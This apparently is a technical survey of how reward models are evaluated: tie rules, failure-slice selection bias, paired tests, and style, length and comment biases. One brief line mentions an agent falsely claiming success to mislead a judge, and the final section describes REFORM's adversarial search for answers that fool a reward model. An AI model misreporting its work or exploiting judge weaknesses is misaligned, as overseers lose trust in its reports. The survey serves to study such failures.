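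Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers red, green and blue scores of 5, 4 and 3, and the wrong answer brown 1.5. All the correct answers beat brown, so the model earns 0.6. But blue leads brown by only 1.5, while red leads blue by 2, so the model fails the second part. If brown scored 0.5 instead, the model would earn full marks, even though red would still lead blue by 2 points.

A model can do well overall and less well on ties. In Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average across the six categories (84.1) but scored 81.2 on Ties. The much larger LMUnit-llama3.1-70b averaged 80.5 but scored 90.6 on Ties.

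Viswanathan and colleagues object that the Ties score allows large differences between the scores of equally good answers as long as wrong answers are further away. They call such differences oversensitivity. In their Wimbledon example, Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both men won a title in 2019. It also put Farah below Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year.

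They propose two separate measures. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer leads by more than a set tolerance. Specificity is the share of equal pairs whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance. On the Ties prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percent of the score range for each prompt, four reward models did as follows:

| Reward model | Ties score | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
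|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 80.2 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 71.4 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 67.7 | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 49.4 | 93.3% | 35.4% |

All four nearly always scored correct answers clearly above wrong ones, but they also separated more than half of the supposedly equal pairs. The specificity figures may be too low, because Viswanathan and colleagues treat all the wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad. "Brown" is arguably a better answer to the rainbow question than "Tuesday", yet scoring the two differently would lower a model's specificity.

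Perfect accuracy on unequal pairs is compatible with severe oversensitivity. Viswanathan and colleagues show this with an ideal case in which answers fall into distinct levels of quality, and the scores within each level are spread evenly over a band as wide as the step between levels. Every better answer then scores higher than every worse one. For a tolerance of ε steps, with ε below 1, the results for neighbouring levels are

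discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

At a tolerance of 0.1, the model separates 99.5 percent of unequal pairs but recognises only 19 percent of equal ones. The average of the two measures peaks at 83 percent with a tolerance of two-thirds, where the model separates 78 percent of unequal pairs and recognises 89 percent of equal ones.

They therefore tried grouping similar scores and giving each group a single value. For GRM, specificity rose from 41.4 to 78.5 percent, while discriminative ability fell from 97.0 to 82.6. The average of the two improved, but the RewardBench 2 Ties score dropped from 67.7 to 45.1, even though both tests reward treating equal answers equally. One reason for the drop is that a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt on the accuracy part of the Ties score.

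### How the treatment of ties changes a ranking

When a test has a preferred answer for every pair, researchers can count exact ties as wrong, leave them out or give them half credit, as *IdeaReward* does. The choice matters in IsoVRBench, whose 8,000 pairs each compare a video with a deliberately altered version. The table shows the scores of its nine reward models under all three rules. Each half-credit score is the model's score with ties counted as wrong plus half its tie rate. These scores are accurate to about a quarter of a point because the published tie rates are whole numbers.

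| Reward model | Tie rate | Ties wrong | Ties left out | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% | 69.5% | 69.1% |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 71.3% | 68.5% |
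| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 50.7% | 50.0% |

VisionReward ranks seventh when ties count as wrong, sixth when they get half credit, and second when they are left out. PickScore falls from second to fifth when ties are left out, although its own score doesn't change.

Leaving ties out makes VisionReward look more accurate than it is, because its ties are concentrated on the hard pairs. The published scores imply that it tied on about 42 percent of the shuffled videos, which it judges poorly, but on only 3 percent of the pairs in which a smaller generator made the second video, which it judges well.

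Tie rates also depend on how finely a model scores. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 different scores and rarely tied. LiFT produced only ten, and gave 40 percent of the clips the same score. How researchers read a score can matter too. The general-purpose model Qwen3-VL tied on about half of the pairs in a sample when Li and colleagues used only the digit it gave as its answer. For the main results, they instead averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability of each.

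Li and colleagues count ties as wrong because people can see the difference in these pairs. That is reasonable for testing whether a model detects a difference, but it puts LiFT's score far below chance, even though LiFT is right about half the time on the pairs it does decide. Giving ties half credit yields the accuracy expected if ties were broken at random, so it suits best-of-n selection, where the system has to return one answer. If the two answers are truly equal, a tie deserves full credit. Readers need the tie rate as well under any of these rules.

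*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) shows that ties can mean different things for different judges. A language model answers a series of specific questions about two answers, and each reply is a vote. Pairs with equal votes are ties, which the paper leaves out of its accuracy figures. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash tied on 3.5 percent and got 93.3 percent of the rest right, compared with 21.3 and 66.3 percent for the much weaker Qwen2-VL-7B. Counting each tie as half correct would lower the two models' accuracies to 91.8 and 62.8 percent.

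Each model also gave a single overall verdict on every pair. Gemini's verdicts were right on 94.5 percent of the pairs where the question method had picked a winner, but on only 69.5 percent of those where it had produced a tie. For Qwen, the figures were 69.8 and 66.7 percent. Gemini's ties were mostly pairs that were harder for it to judge, although there were only about 35 of them. Qwen's tied pairs were only slightly harder for it than the rest, so its ties are better evidence about Qwen as a judge than about the answers.

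## Why choosing pairs by a model's errors skews the comparison

A reference model scores 0 percent on the pairs it misclassifies, so any other model can only match or beat it on those pairs. A candidate model can therefore show a large gain on them without being better than the reference model overall.

### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each order 850 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and each is right on 40 pairs that the other gets wrong:

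| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 810 | 40 |
| A wrong | 40 | 110 |

On the 150 pairs that model A misjudges, model B gets 40 right (27 percent) and A gets none. On the pairs that B misjudges, A gets 27 percent right and B gets none. Whichever model researchers use to choose the pairs will look much worse than the other.

Judges of similar overall quality can make errors on different pairs. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged answers written by another model. Some judges had a similar amount of ranking bias, a kind of error that extra computation eventually stopped reducing, but were biased on different pairs.

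B is right on one of A's errors exactly when it ranks the two answers in the opposite order. Its score on those errors therefore measures how often it reverses A's ordering, which is a poor guide to its quality. Tossing a coin would score about 50 percent on A's 150 errors, nearly twice B's score. A model that reversed all of A's orderings would score 100 percent on those errors but 15 percent on the full set.

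To find out whether B is better, researchers also need its results on the 850 pairs that A gets right. The full-set change is

change in accuracy = (pairs only B gets right − pairs only A gets right) / all pairs

For B this is (40 − 40)/1,000, or zero. The coin gets right about 75 of the pairs that A gets wrong, but gets wrong about 425 of the pairs that A gets right, so its accuracy is 35 points lower than A's.

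### Near-ties and regression to the mean

Adding near-ties to the slice lifts the reference model A's score above zero but doesn't make the comparison fair. A's margin on a pair depends partly on how different the two answers are and partly on quirks of A, such as those caused by the order of its training data. Selecting A's lowest margins favours pairs where those quirks lowered the margin. The other model, B, has its own quirks, which mostly affect other pairs, so its margins on the slice tend to be closer to its usual level, an effect called regression to the mean.

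Suppose the margins of A and B both follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so that each model orders 84 percent of pairs correctly, and suppose their margins have a correlation of 0.8. On pairs where A's margin is m, B's margin averages

1 + 0.8 × (m − 1)

At m = −1, B's average margin is −0.6, and B is right on 16 percent of the pairs. Where A gives an exact tie, B's average margin is 0.2, and B is right on 63 percent. A two-sided rule, which selects only A's near-ties, also favours B, because A is right on only about half of those pairs.

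The table shows how both models do on slices made from A's lowest margins.

| Share of pairs in the slice | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Lowest 20% | 21% | 44% |
| Lowest 30% | 47% | 55% |
| Lowest 50% | 68% | 69% |
| All pairs | 84% | 84% |

A researcher who tested only on the lowest 20 percent of pairs would report a gain of more than 20 points for a model that is no better. This apparent gain shrinks as more pairs are included and disappears on the full set.

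### What the failure-aware study's counts show

Patel and colleagues published the counts needed for a fair comparison. They used two recovered rewards to classify 10,000 online comments as toxic or harmless. One reward came from ordinary maximum entropy training and the other from the failure-aware version that uses the margin rule.

| | Failure-aware right | Failure-aware wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right | 7,245 | 457 |
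| Ordinary wrong | 1,001 | 1,297 |

The failure-aware method is right on 1,001 of the ordinary method's 2,298 errors, or 44 percent. But the ordinary method is also right on 457 of the failure-aware method's 1,754 errors, or 26 percent, so quoting only the 44 percent would greatly exaggerate the improvement. The fair summary is the rise in accuracy from 77.0 to 82.5 percent.

The failure-aware method misclassified 457 comments that the ordinary method had classified correctly, so it had to correct 457 of the ordinary method's 2,298 errors, or 20 percent, to break even. It corrected many more than that, so the improvement on these comments is real.

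Patel and colleagues add that the improvements are concentrated on failure slices. This is almost unavoidable, because one method can only correct items that the other gets wrong. It would be more informative to group the comments by how close the ordinary method's score is to its cut-off, then count both gains and losses in each group. The failure-aware method might correct many close cases but misjudge almost as many that the ordinary method got right.

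The failure-aware method's accuracy advantage was larger on 1,000 training examples (8.0 points) than on the test comments (5.4 points). On the training examples, the failure-aware method was 91.3 percent accurate and the ordinary method was 83.3 percent accurate. Only the failure-aware method was right on 109 of these examples, and only the ordinary method was right on 29.

It is unclear which test comments the counts cover. Elsewhere in the paper, Patel and colleagues say the held-out test set, drawn from the same source, has 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments.

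### How model-based filtering changes rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this kind of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered four language-understanding tests with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text, removed the test questions that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process until few questions qualified for removal. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

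Filtering with a stronger model left harder questions. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

The ranking of models changed with the filter, even when Phang and colleagues excluded models that shared a base with it. They suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the models may score so close to chance that their order depends on a few questions. Models that did share a base with the filter were affected more, with nearly all falling several places and none rising.

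Filtering also tended to keep questions whose labels people disagreed on. Five people had labelled each question in two of the tests, and they agreed less on the questions left after filtering as the filter model got stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggested that combining several filter models might spread the unfair effect, but expected the contested labels to remain.

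A ranking can change even when the selection is fair, because hard items may test something different from easy ones. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, kept every test item but gave more weight to those that simple classifiers found hard to predict. Eight of the ten models they ranked changed rank. When they instead weighted items by each model's own confidence, six models moved, each by one place.

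These experiments used models that are now very old. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, provides a more recent and precise test, using benchmarks whose makers removed questions that too many models in a panel answered correctly. A model's vote matters only when the other models' votes leave a question right at the cut-off. The question then stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model answers correctly, so a model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions.

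Li proves this by giving the model's seat on the panel to an outside model. The cost of having voted is

loss = (e · a + l · (1 − a)) / n

where n is the number of questions kept when the model votes, e is how many of those the outsider's vote would have removed, and l is how many other questions the outsider's vote would have kept. The model's accuracy on the set built with the outsider's vote is a. No term can be negative. For example, if n is 200, e and l are both 10 and a is 30 percent, the loss is (3 + 7)/200, or 5 points.

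The extreme case is a slice of A's errors, where A is the only member of the panel. With B as the outsider, e and l are both 40, n is 150 and a is 27 percent. The formula gives a loss of 27 points, which is A's whole score.

In real panels, the loss is smaller and shrinks as the panel grows. Li rebuilt panels at random from stored results on BigCodeBench, a programming test, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test. On BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 points with eight models voting and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

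The effect also spread beyond the answers that had decided the votes. BigCodeBench gives each task in two formats, and when eight models voted with their answers in one format, they still lost 1.24 points on their answers in the other. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family also lost 0.66 points compared with a more varied panel. Many reward models share a base model, so a slice built from the errors of one Llama-based reward model could be unfairly hard for another.

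Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose makers used eight models to filter the original questions. Five of those models had stored results, and they scored 1.68 points lower on the retained questions than other models of similar overall accuracy. The differences ranged from a 5.4-point loss for Llama-2-13b to a 1.1-point gain for Yi-6B.

The retained questions changed the order of 261 of 2,775 pairs of systems, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets of questions. Most of these changes involved systems that scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30 percent, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random selection would produce. This supports Phang and colleagues' suspicion that near-chance scores cause much of the instability.

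Whether a system descended from the filter models also mattered. When Li added 79 systems that did, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to the sampling of questions. In all 36, the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, and four of the eight filter models came from that family. MMLU-Pro's makers also removed some questions in a later review, so the filter may not explain the whole effect.

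### A slice gain with nothing to correct

A slice can also favour a candidate when neither model's errors define it. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) tried to make scores depend less on surface cues. Apart from a controlled experiment on code, they worked with scores for single items. Their main test used the question-answering dataset SQuAD. A model scored the relevance of each of 8,000 sentences to a question, and the label recorded whether the sentence contained the answer.

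A separate predictor labeled the examples using only surface cues, such as a sentence's length and the words it shared with the question. The slice consisted of the examples it got wrong. Weon and Kang then estimated how much of each relevance score the surface cues could predict, and subtracted that part. They used AUC to measure how well the resulting scores separated sentences that contained the answer from those that did not.

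| Dataset | Slice before | Slice after | Full set before | Full set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.706 | 0.882 | 0.932 | 0.836 |
| DuoRC | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.951 | 0.867 |
| Natural Questions | 0.402 | 0.658 | 0.783 | 0.717 |

On all three, results improved on the slice and got worse on the full set. The adjusted score was also worse at finding the right sentence for a given question. On SQuAD questions with at least one sentence in the slice, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right sentence fell from 0.876 to 0.824.

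The slice favours the adjustment because its sentences have misleading surface cues, which make good sentences look bad and bad ones look good. Subtracting the influence of these cues raises the scores of good sentences and lowers the scores of bad ones. Outside the slice, the cues correctly indicate quality, so subtracting their influence makes the scores less accurate.

This happens even when the original score has no bias to correct. In the next table, each invented item's score equals its true quality. Quality tends to rise with the surface cue, so a statistical model predicts a score of 0.8 times the cue, and the adjustment subtracts that prediction.

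| Item | Cue | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, misleading cue | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bad, misleading cue | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Good, helpful cue | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Bad, helpful cue | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The adjustment widens the gap between good and bad from 0.4 to 1.2 on the two items with misleading cues, but it reverses a correct order on the other two.

Weon and Kang simulated the same situation with 500,000 items. The unadjusted score was nearly perfect because it depended only on true quality and a little noise, while the surface cue had a correlation of 0.8 with quality. The adjustment raised AUC from 0.903 to 0.987 on the slice but lowered it from 0.973 to 0.748 on the full set. Someone who saw only the slice would wrongly conclude that the adjustment had improved the score.

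The slice gain seems to depend on using related features both to choose the slice and to make the adjustment, as two of their controls suggest. In one, they built artificial predictors that were as accurate as the surface predictor but whose errors were unrelated to surface cues. On slices defined by those errors, the adjustment lowered AUC on SQuAD by 0.098, the same as on the full set. In the other, they used one group of surface features to define the slice and only the remaining features to make the adjustment. None of the seven usable slices improved, and four got worse.

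The same could happen with reward models. If a model favours long answers, a candidate that simply favours short ones would do well on the pairs that model misjudges, even if it is no better at judging quality.

### Choosing the pairs and scoring them separately

One remedy is to let a third model define the slice, so that neither of the models being compared starts with a score of zero. If the third model shares a base model with the reference model, the slice will probably still be harder for the reference model than for the candidate. A panel of models from several families reduces this risk, but Li's results show that models that vote on the panel are still penalized.

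Using separate labels to select and score the pairs addresses a different part of the problem, which is mistakes in the labels. Suppose a reward model and two annotators each identify the better answer in 90 percent of 1,000 pairs, and their mistakes are independent. The model's choice differs from the first annotator's on 180 pairs. The model is wrong on 90 of them, and the annotator is wrong on the other 90. If researchers score those 180 pairs with the second annotator's labels instead of the first's, the model's accuracy rises from 0 to 50 percent.

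Fresh labels help only to the extent that annotators make mistakes independently. When Weon and Kang used one annotator's answers to define the SQuAD slice and other annotators' answers to score it, the gain fell only from 0.176 to 0.155. But the annotators had done the same task and agreed on 97.3 percent of the labels, so they may well have made some of the same mistakes. In a simulation with independent errors, the gain fell from about 0.5 to between 0.06 and 0.24. Fresh labels also can't correct for the reference model's quirks, which would still make its real errors more common in the slice.

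Researchers can estimate the size of that remaining effect by retraining the reference model with a different random seed and scoring the copy on the slice. In the normal-distribution example, a copy whose margins correlated at 0.8 with the original's would score 44 percent on the lowest 20 percent of pairs, where the original scores 21. If a candidate scored 50 percent, only 6 points of its 29-point lead over the original would need another explanation. Averaging over several copies makes this estimate more reliable. Patel and colleagues trained their methods with several random seeds, so they could have compared two runs of the ordinary method this way.

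A copy may still be too weak a control. A candidate with a different base model or training data will usually disagree with the reference model more often than a copy does, so it can score higher than the copy on the slice even if it is no better overall.

Researchers can also build a slice from each model's errors and report both cross-scores, like the 44 and 26 percent in the failure-aware study, or combine the errors into one slice that treats both models alike. In that study, at least one method misjudged 2,755 comments. The failure-aware method is right on 36 percent of them and the ordinary method on 17 percent. The gap is about 20 points, compared with 5.4 on the full set, because the combined slice leaves out the 7,245 comments that both methods get right. But the combined slice always favours the same method as the full set.

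Choosing the top model on a leaderboard tends to favour one that was lucky on those tasks, a problem known as the winner's curse. The held-out test in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) avoids this by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring the selected models on the other half. Splitting preference pairs can also help if researchers use the first half to look for a recognisable group, such as polite refusals, and the second half to measure accuracy on every pair in that group. Applying the margin rule to each half would achieve nothing, because the reference model would score 0 percent on its errors in both.

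### Paired tests and small slices

A paired test can show whether the difference between two models on the same items is larger than chance would produce. McNemar's test ignores the items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If b items favour one model and c favour the other, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

When the models are equally accurate, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. For the 10,000 comments it is

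(1,001 − 457)² / (1,001 + 457) = 203

so chance in the choice of comments can't plausibly explain the gain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 4.7 to 6.2 points. If the counts in fact came from only 2,000 comments in the same proportions, the interval would widen to between 3.8 and 7.1 points, which still excludes zero.

The test works on the full set or on a subset chosen without using either model's errors. Models A and B are equally good, and the statistic comparing them over all 1,000 pairs is zero. On A's errors alone, 40 pairs favour B and none can favour A, so the statistic is 40 and we would wrongly conclude that B is far better.

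Applying the test to smaller groups can show where the evidence is weak. Patel and colleagues also count the comments that only one method got right for each of four kinds of toxicity, and say their method has an advantage in all four. For obscene comments the counts are 496 to 89, which gives a test statistic of 283. For threats they are 31 to 24, and the statistic is 0.9. If the two methods were equally good at recognising threats, a split at least that uneven would occur about 40 percent of the time.

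McNemar's test treats the trained models as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the same training method would win again with another random seed. To check that, researchers need to repeat the comparison over several training runs. A paired test may also find no clear winner. Li cites a study of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, in which exact paired tests found no significant difference between any neighbouring entries in the top 30.

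Small slices need their own confidence intervals. A model that orders 8 of 20 pairs correctly scores 40 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 61 percent. On one of Weon and Kang's slices, which had 455 items, the gain in AUC was about 0.20, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.450. Items that share a prompt also provide less information than the same number of unrelated items, so for sentences that answer the same question, Weon and Kang calculated intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single sentences.

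### Reporting every threshold and the full-set change

A candidate's gain on a slice depends on the threshold that defines the slice, so researchers should report results for a range of thresholds, ending with the full set. In the normal-distribution example, B's lead falls from 28 points on the lowest 10 percent of pairs to 1 point on the lowest half and zero on the full set. A candidate that was better overall would still lead on the full set. A candidate that did better on hard pairs but worse on easy ones would fall behind as the slice grew.

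Reporting only the best threshold would add another selection effect. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a related problem, in which researchers choose the better of two options and then calculate an interval for its score. In simulations where the options were close, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 89.8 percent of the time. Picking the threshold with the largest gain could make the reported interval misleading in a similar way.

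Readers also need to know how the slice was chosen. Li recommends naming the models that voted and their families, stating the selection rule and how it handles ties, and keeping the results for every item. Researchers should also state whether a model under test, or a relative of it, helped choose the items. For a failure slice, that means naming the reference model and listing which candidates share its base.

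Every report of a gain on a slice should also give the change on the full set, as Weon and Kang recommend for their adjusted scores. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the candidate got worse on the other pairs. When the metric is accuracy, the full-set change is the average of the changes on the slice and on the other pairs, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

In the failure-aware study, the ordinary method misjudges 23.0 percent of the comments. The failure-aware method gains 43.6 points on those comments and loses 5.9 points on the rest, where the ordinary method scores 100 percent by definition. Weighted by each group's share of the comments, the gain is 10.0 points and the loss is 4.6, so the improvement on the full set is 5.4 points.

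## Where reward models fail on hard pairs

A reward model's errors on hard pairs can be random, or they can share a cause, such as a tendency to favour long answers. Purely random errors would leave accuracy at about 50 percent at worst. A score well below 50 percent means that something in the pairs leads the model to prefer the wrong answer, unless many of the labels are wrong. Reading the errors can suggest the cause. To confirm it, researchers need to change only the suspected feature in each pair and see whether the scores change.

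### Length and formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of test possible for style. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers for most of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts. Earlier tests often paired a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, so a reward model could do well by recognising the stronger model's writing. For general questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a correct answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect.

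They then produced every answer in three styles, which gives nine pairs for each prompt:

| | Wrong, brief | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, brief | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with formatting | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In normal pairs, both answers have the same style, so accuracy depends on whether the reward model detects the error. The drop in accuracy from normal to hard pairs measures how much a more elaborate style helps the wrong answer.

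One prompt about Schrödinger's cat shows both weaknesses. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct answer 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66. A failure slice would include the pairs matching each wrong answer with the correct one, but it wouldn't separate the model's insensitivity to the error from the effect of the padding.

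The table compares two models from the original study with four from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which appeared in July 2025.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
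| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with a larger dataset | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first model in the table had the best overall average in 2024, but it judged only 28.4 percent of hard pairs correctly in mathematics and 30.7 percent in code. Random errors can't explain scores that low. Of the 20 best models that Liu and colleagues list, 13 scored below 50 percent on hard pairs.

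SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it seems to favour shorter or plainer answers. A test of hard pairs alone would have ranked it first among the 20. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a similar problem in reward models that add up separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. In these models, a penalty for verbosity can outweigh an advantage in quality, which lowers their accuracy on easy pairs.

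Hard-pair accuracy is much higher than in 2024, but style still affects reward models' judgments. Even the best model in the table makes about twice as many errors on hard pairs as on normal ones. The base model also affects accuracy. The two 8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 share a training pipeline, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026), yet they differ by 16 points on hard pairs.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that writes out the differences between two answers, marks each one as material or immaterial, and turns the material ones into criteria before it chooses an answer. The larger version averaged 76.1 percent on RM-Bench, with 73.1 percent on chat and 63.2 percent on code. The paper says the model beats all open-source reward models, but the comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose best average is 96.0 percent.

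RM-Bench shows that elaborate answers have an unfair advantage, but not exactly why. GPT-4o produced the brief versions by summarising the detailed ones, which shortened the correct chat answers from an average of 351 tokens (words or parts of words) to 40. Summarising removes content as well as polish, and some readers might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one small error to a correct answer of two sentences.

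### Comments on buggy code

Weon and Kang changed much less. They took 353 short Python exercises and made four solutions to each: a correct one, a copy with a single bug, and versions of both with added comments and descriptions. They ran every solution to confirm that the additions did not change whether it passed the tests.

An older public reward model from the OpenAssistant project preferred the terse correct solution to the commented buggy one only 50.7 percent of the time. When the comments were on the correct solution instead, it chose correctly 61.5 percent of the time. The first result is near chance because correctness and comments raised the average score by almost the same amount. Being correct was worth 0.158 points between terse solutions, and adding comments to a buggy solution was worth 0.154. In one exercise, the task is to cube each number in a list, but the buggy solution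 raises each number to the fourth power. The terse correct solution scored −0.984, slightly below the commented buggy one at −0.955.

Here the design does show the cause, because only the comments changed. A list of the model's errors would have been much less clear, since it would contain about 174 pairs with comments on the buggy solution and about 136 with comments on the correct one. Those 136 would seem to contradict the idea that comments mislead the model.

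The cause is also narrower than a general bias towards length. Adding one bare comment line lowered the scores by 0.20 to 0.23 points, while a fuller description raised them. A larger model from the same family had the opposite bias. Weon and Kang's statistical correction for style reduced the gap between the two comparisons from 10.8 to 3.7 points. But when comments were added in three other ways, it overcorrected one effect, reduced another and increased the third.

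Three newer judges separated correct from buggy solutions far better, scoring 0.83 to 0.98 on a paired measure, compared with 0.58 for the old reward model. Their scores also showed no overall dependence on comments, though other surface cues, such as an agent's false claim of success, can still mislead newer judges. The newer judges are general-purpose, instruction-following language models, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference in training removed the weakness.

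### Shortcuts from the training data

Reward models can pick up surface cues because the cues often predict the label in their training data. *DynaCF* (2026) calls this shortcut learning and lists length, formatting, confident wording and stock phrases among the cues.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested how such shortcuts interact with memory. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and missing from the other five. For each pair they calculated

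memorisation = (average probability of the label when the pair is in the training data) − (average probability when it is not)

If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30, memorisation is 0.65. The researchers held out whole users at a time, so the model must have learned something specific from that pair or from others by the same person. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, what the model learned from other people's pairs is already enough for it to judge this one.

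The researchers then looked for features that predicted memorisation in two collections of human comparisons. One collection, PRISM, contains answers from 21 language models, and one of the strongest predictors there was which models wrote the two answers. The reward models generally scored some language models' answers higher than others'. When a person preferred the answer from a usually low-scoring model, the reward models did much worse on the pair if they hadn't been trained on it.

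On new pairs, the reward models relied on a rough rule that the longer or more complex answer is better, and they memorised exceptions to it. The most heavily memorised PRISM pairs included some whose preferred answer was a single word. Similarly, the models readily favoured answers that complied with a request but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found more memorisation on pairs where people had a strong preference. They argue that this wastes the model's capacity, because an ideal reward model would memorise difficult comparisons and handle obvious ones with general rules. In PRISM, part of this result may come from the training method, which used the strength of each preference directly. But the second dataset showed the same pattern, even though its training didn't use preference strength directly.

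Comparing runs with and without a pair shows that memorisation occurred, which a list of errors from one trained model could not show. The evidence linking memorisation to model identity or length is weaker. Verhoeven and colleagues describe these links as associations and note that the estimates are noisy because they rest on five runs without each pair. Their features explained 39 percent of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33 percent in the other dataset. Model identity also has some value as a cue, since people tended to prefer the models that scored well. Researchers could measure how much a reward model depends on this cue by testing it, as the paper recommends, on answers from language models absent from the training data.

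### Rare kinds of toxic text

Some failures might come from having too few examples of a category. In their failure-aware study, Patel and colleagues use an automatic classifier to sort online comments into four types of toxicity. The last column below shows, among comments that only one method got right, the share that the failure-aware method got right.

| Type | Both right | Only failure-aware right | Only ordinary right | Failure-aware share |
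|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 4,382 | 496 | 89 | 85% |
| Insult | 2,528 | 403 | 155 | 72% |
| Identity attack | 250 | 41 | 18 | 69% |
| Threat | 108 | 31 | 24 | 56% |

McNemar's test shows a clear advantage for the failure-aware method on obscene comments and also supports one on insults and identity attacks, but not on threats. On threats, the failure-aware method was right in 56 percent of the cases where the two methods disagreed, with a 95 percent interval of about 43 to 69 percent. If that share held, the test would need about 240 disagreements to find a significant difference, more than four times as many as the study has.

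Threats were also rare in the training examples. At least one method was right on 32 of them, compared with 543 obscene examples. This suggests that scarcity limits what either method learns about threats. But threats may also be difficult because their wording is different, however many examples there are. When Patel and colleagues trained on one type of toxicity and tested on the others, threats had the least in common with the rest. Varying only the number of threats in the training data would help separate the two explanations.

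The table can't show that threats are harder than other types, because it leaves out the comments that both methods got wrong, which are needed to calculate either method's accuracy on any type. The types also seem to overlap, since the "both right" column adds up to 7,268, but both methods were right on only 7,245 comments in the whole test.

A change in the cut-off between toxic and harmless could explain some of the gains. If the four types contain only toxic comments, a method that called more text toxic would improve on all of them and do worse on harmless comments. At least 171 of the 457 comments that only the ordinary method got right fall outside the four types, which would fit this explanation. A separate row of results for harmless comments would show whether it is correct.

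### Answers unlike the training data

A fixed test set contains few answers of kinds that its makers didn't think of. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to search for such answers. Their method, REFORM, starts with a language model trained to write the preferred kind of answer. At each step it takes the five most likely next tokens and picks the one with the lowest value of

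reward − α · log(probability of the token)

where α controls how much weight fluency gets. The paper prints a plus sign here, which would favour unlikely tokens if α is positive. The intended result is a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed labels and picks tokens that raise the reward. A new answer counts as a failure if it reverses the original order, for example when a new good answer scores below the old bad one.

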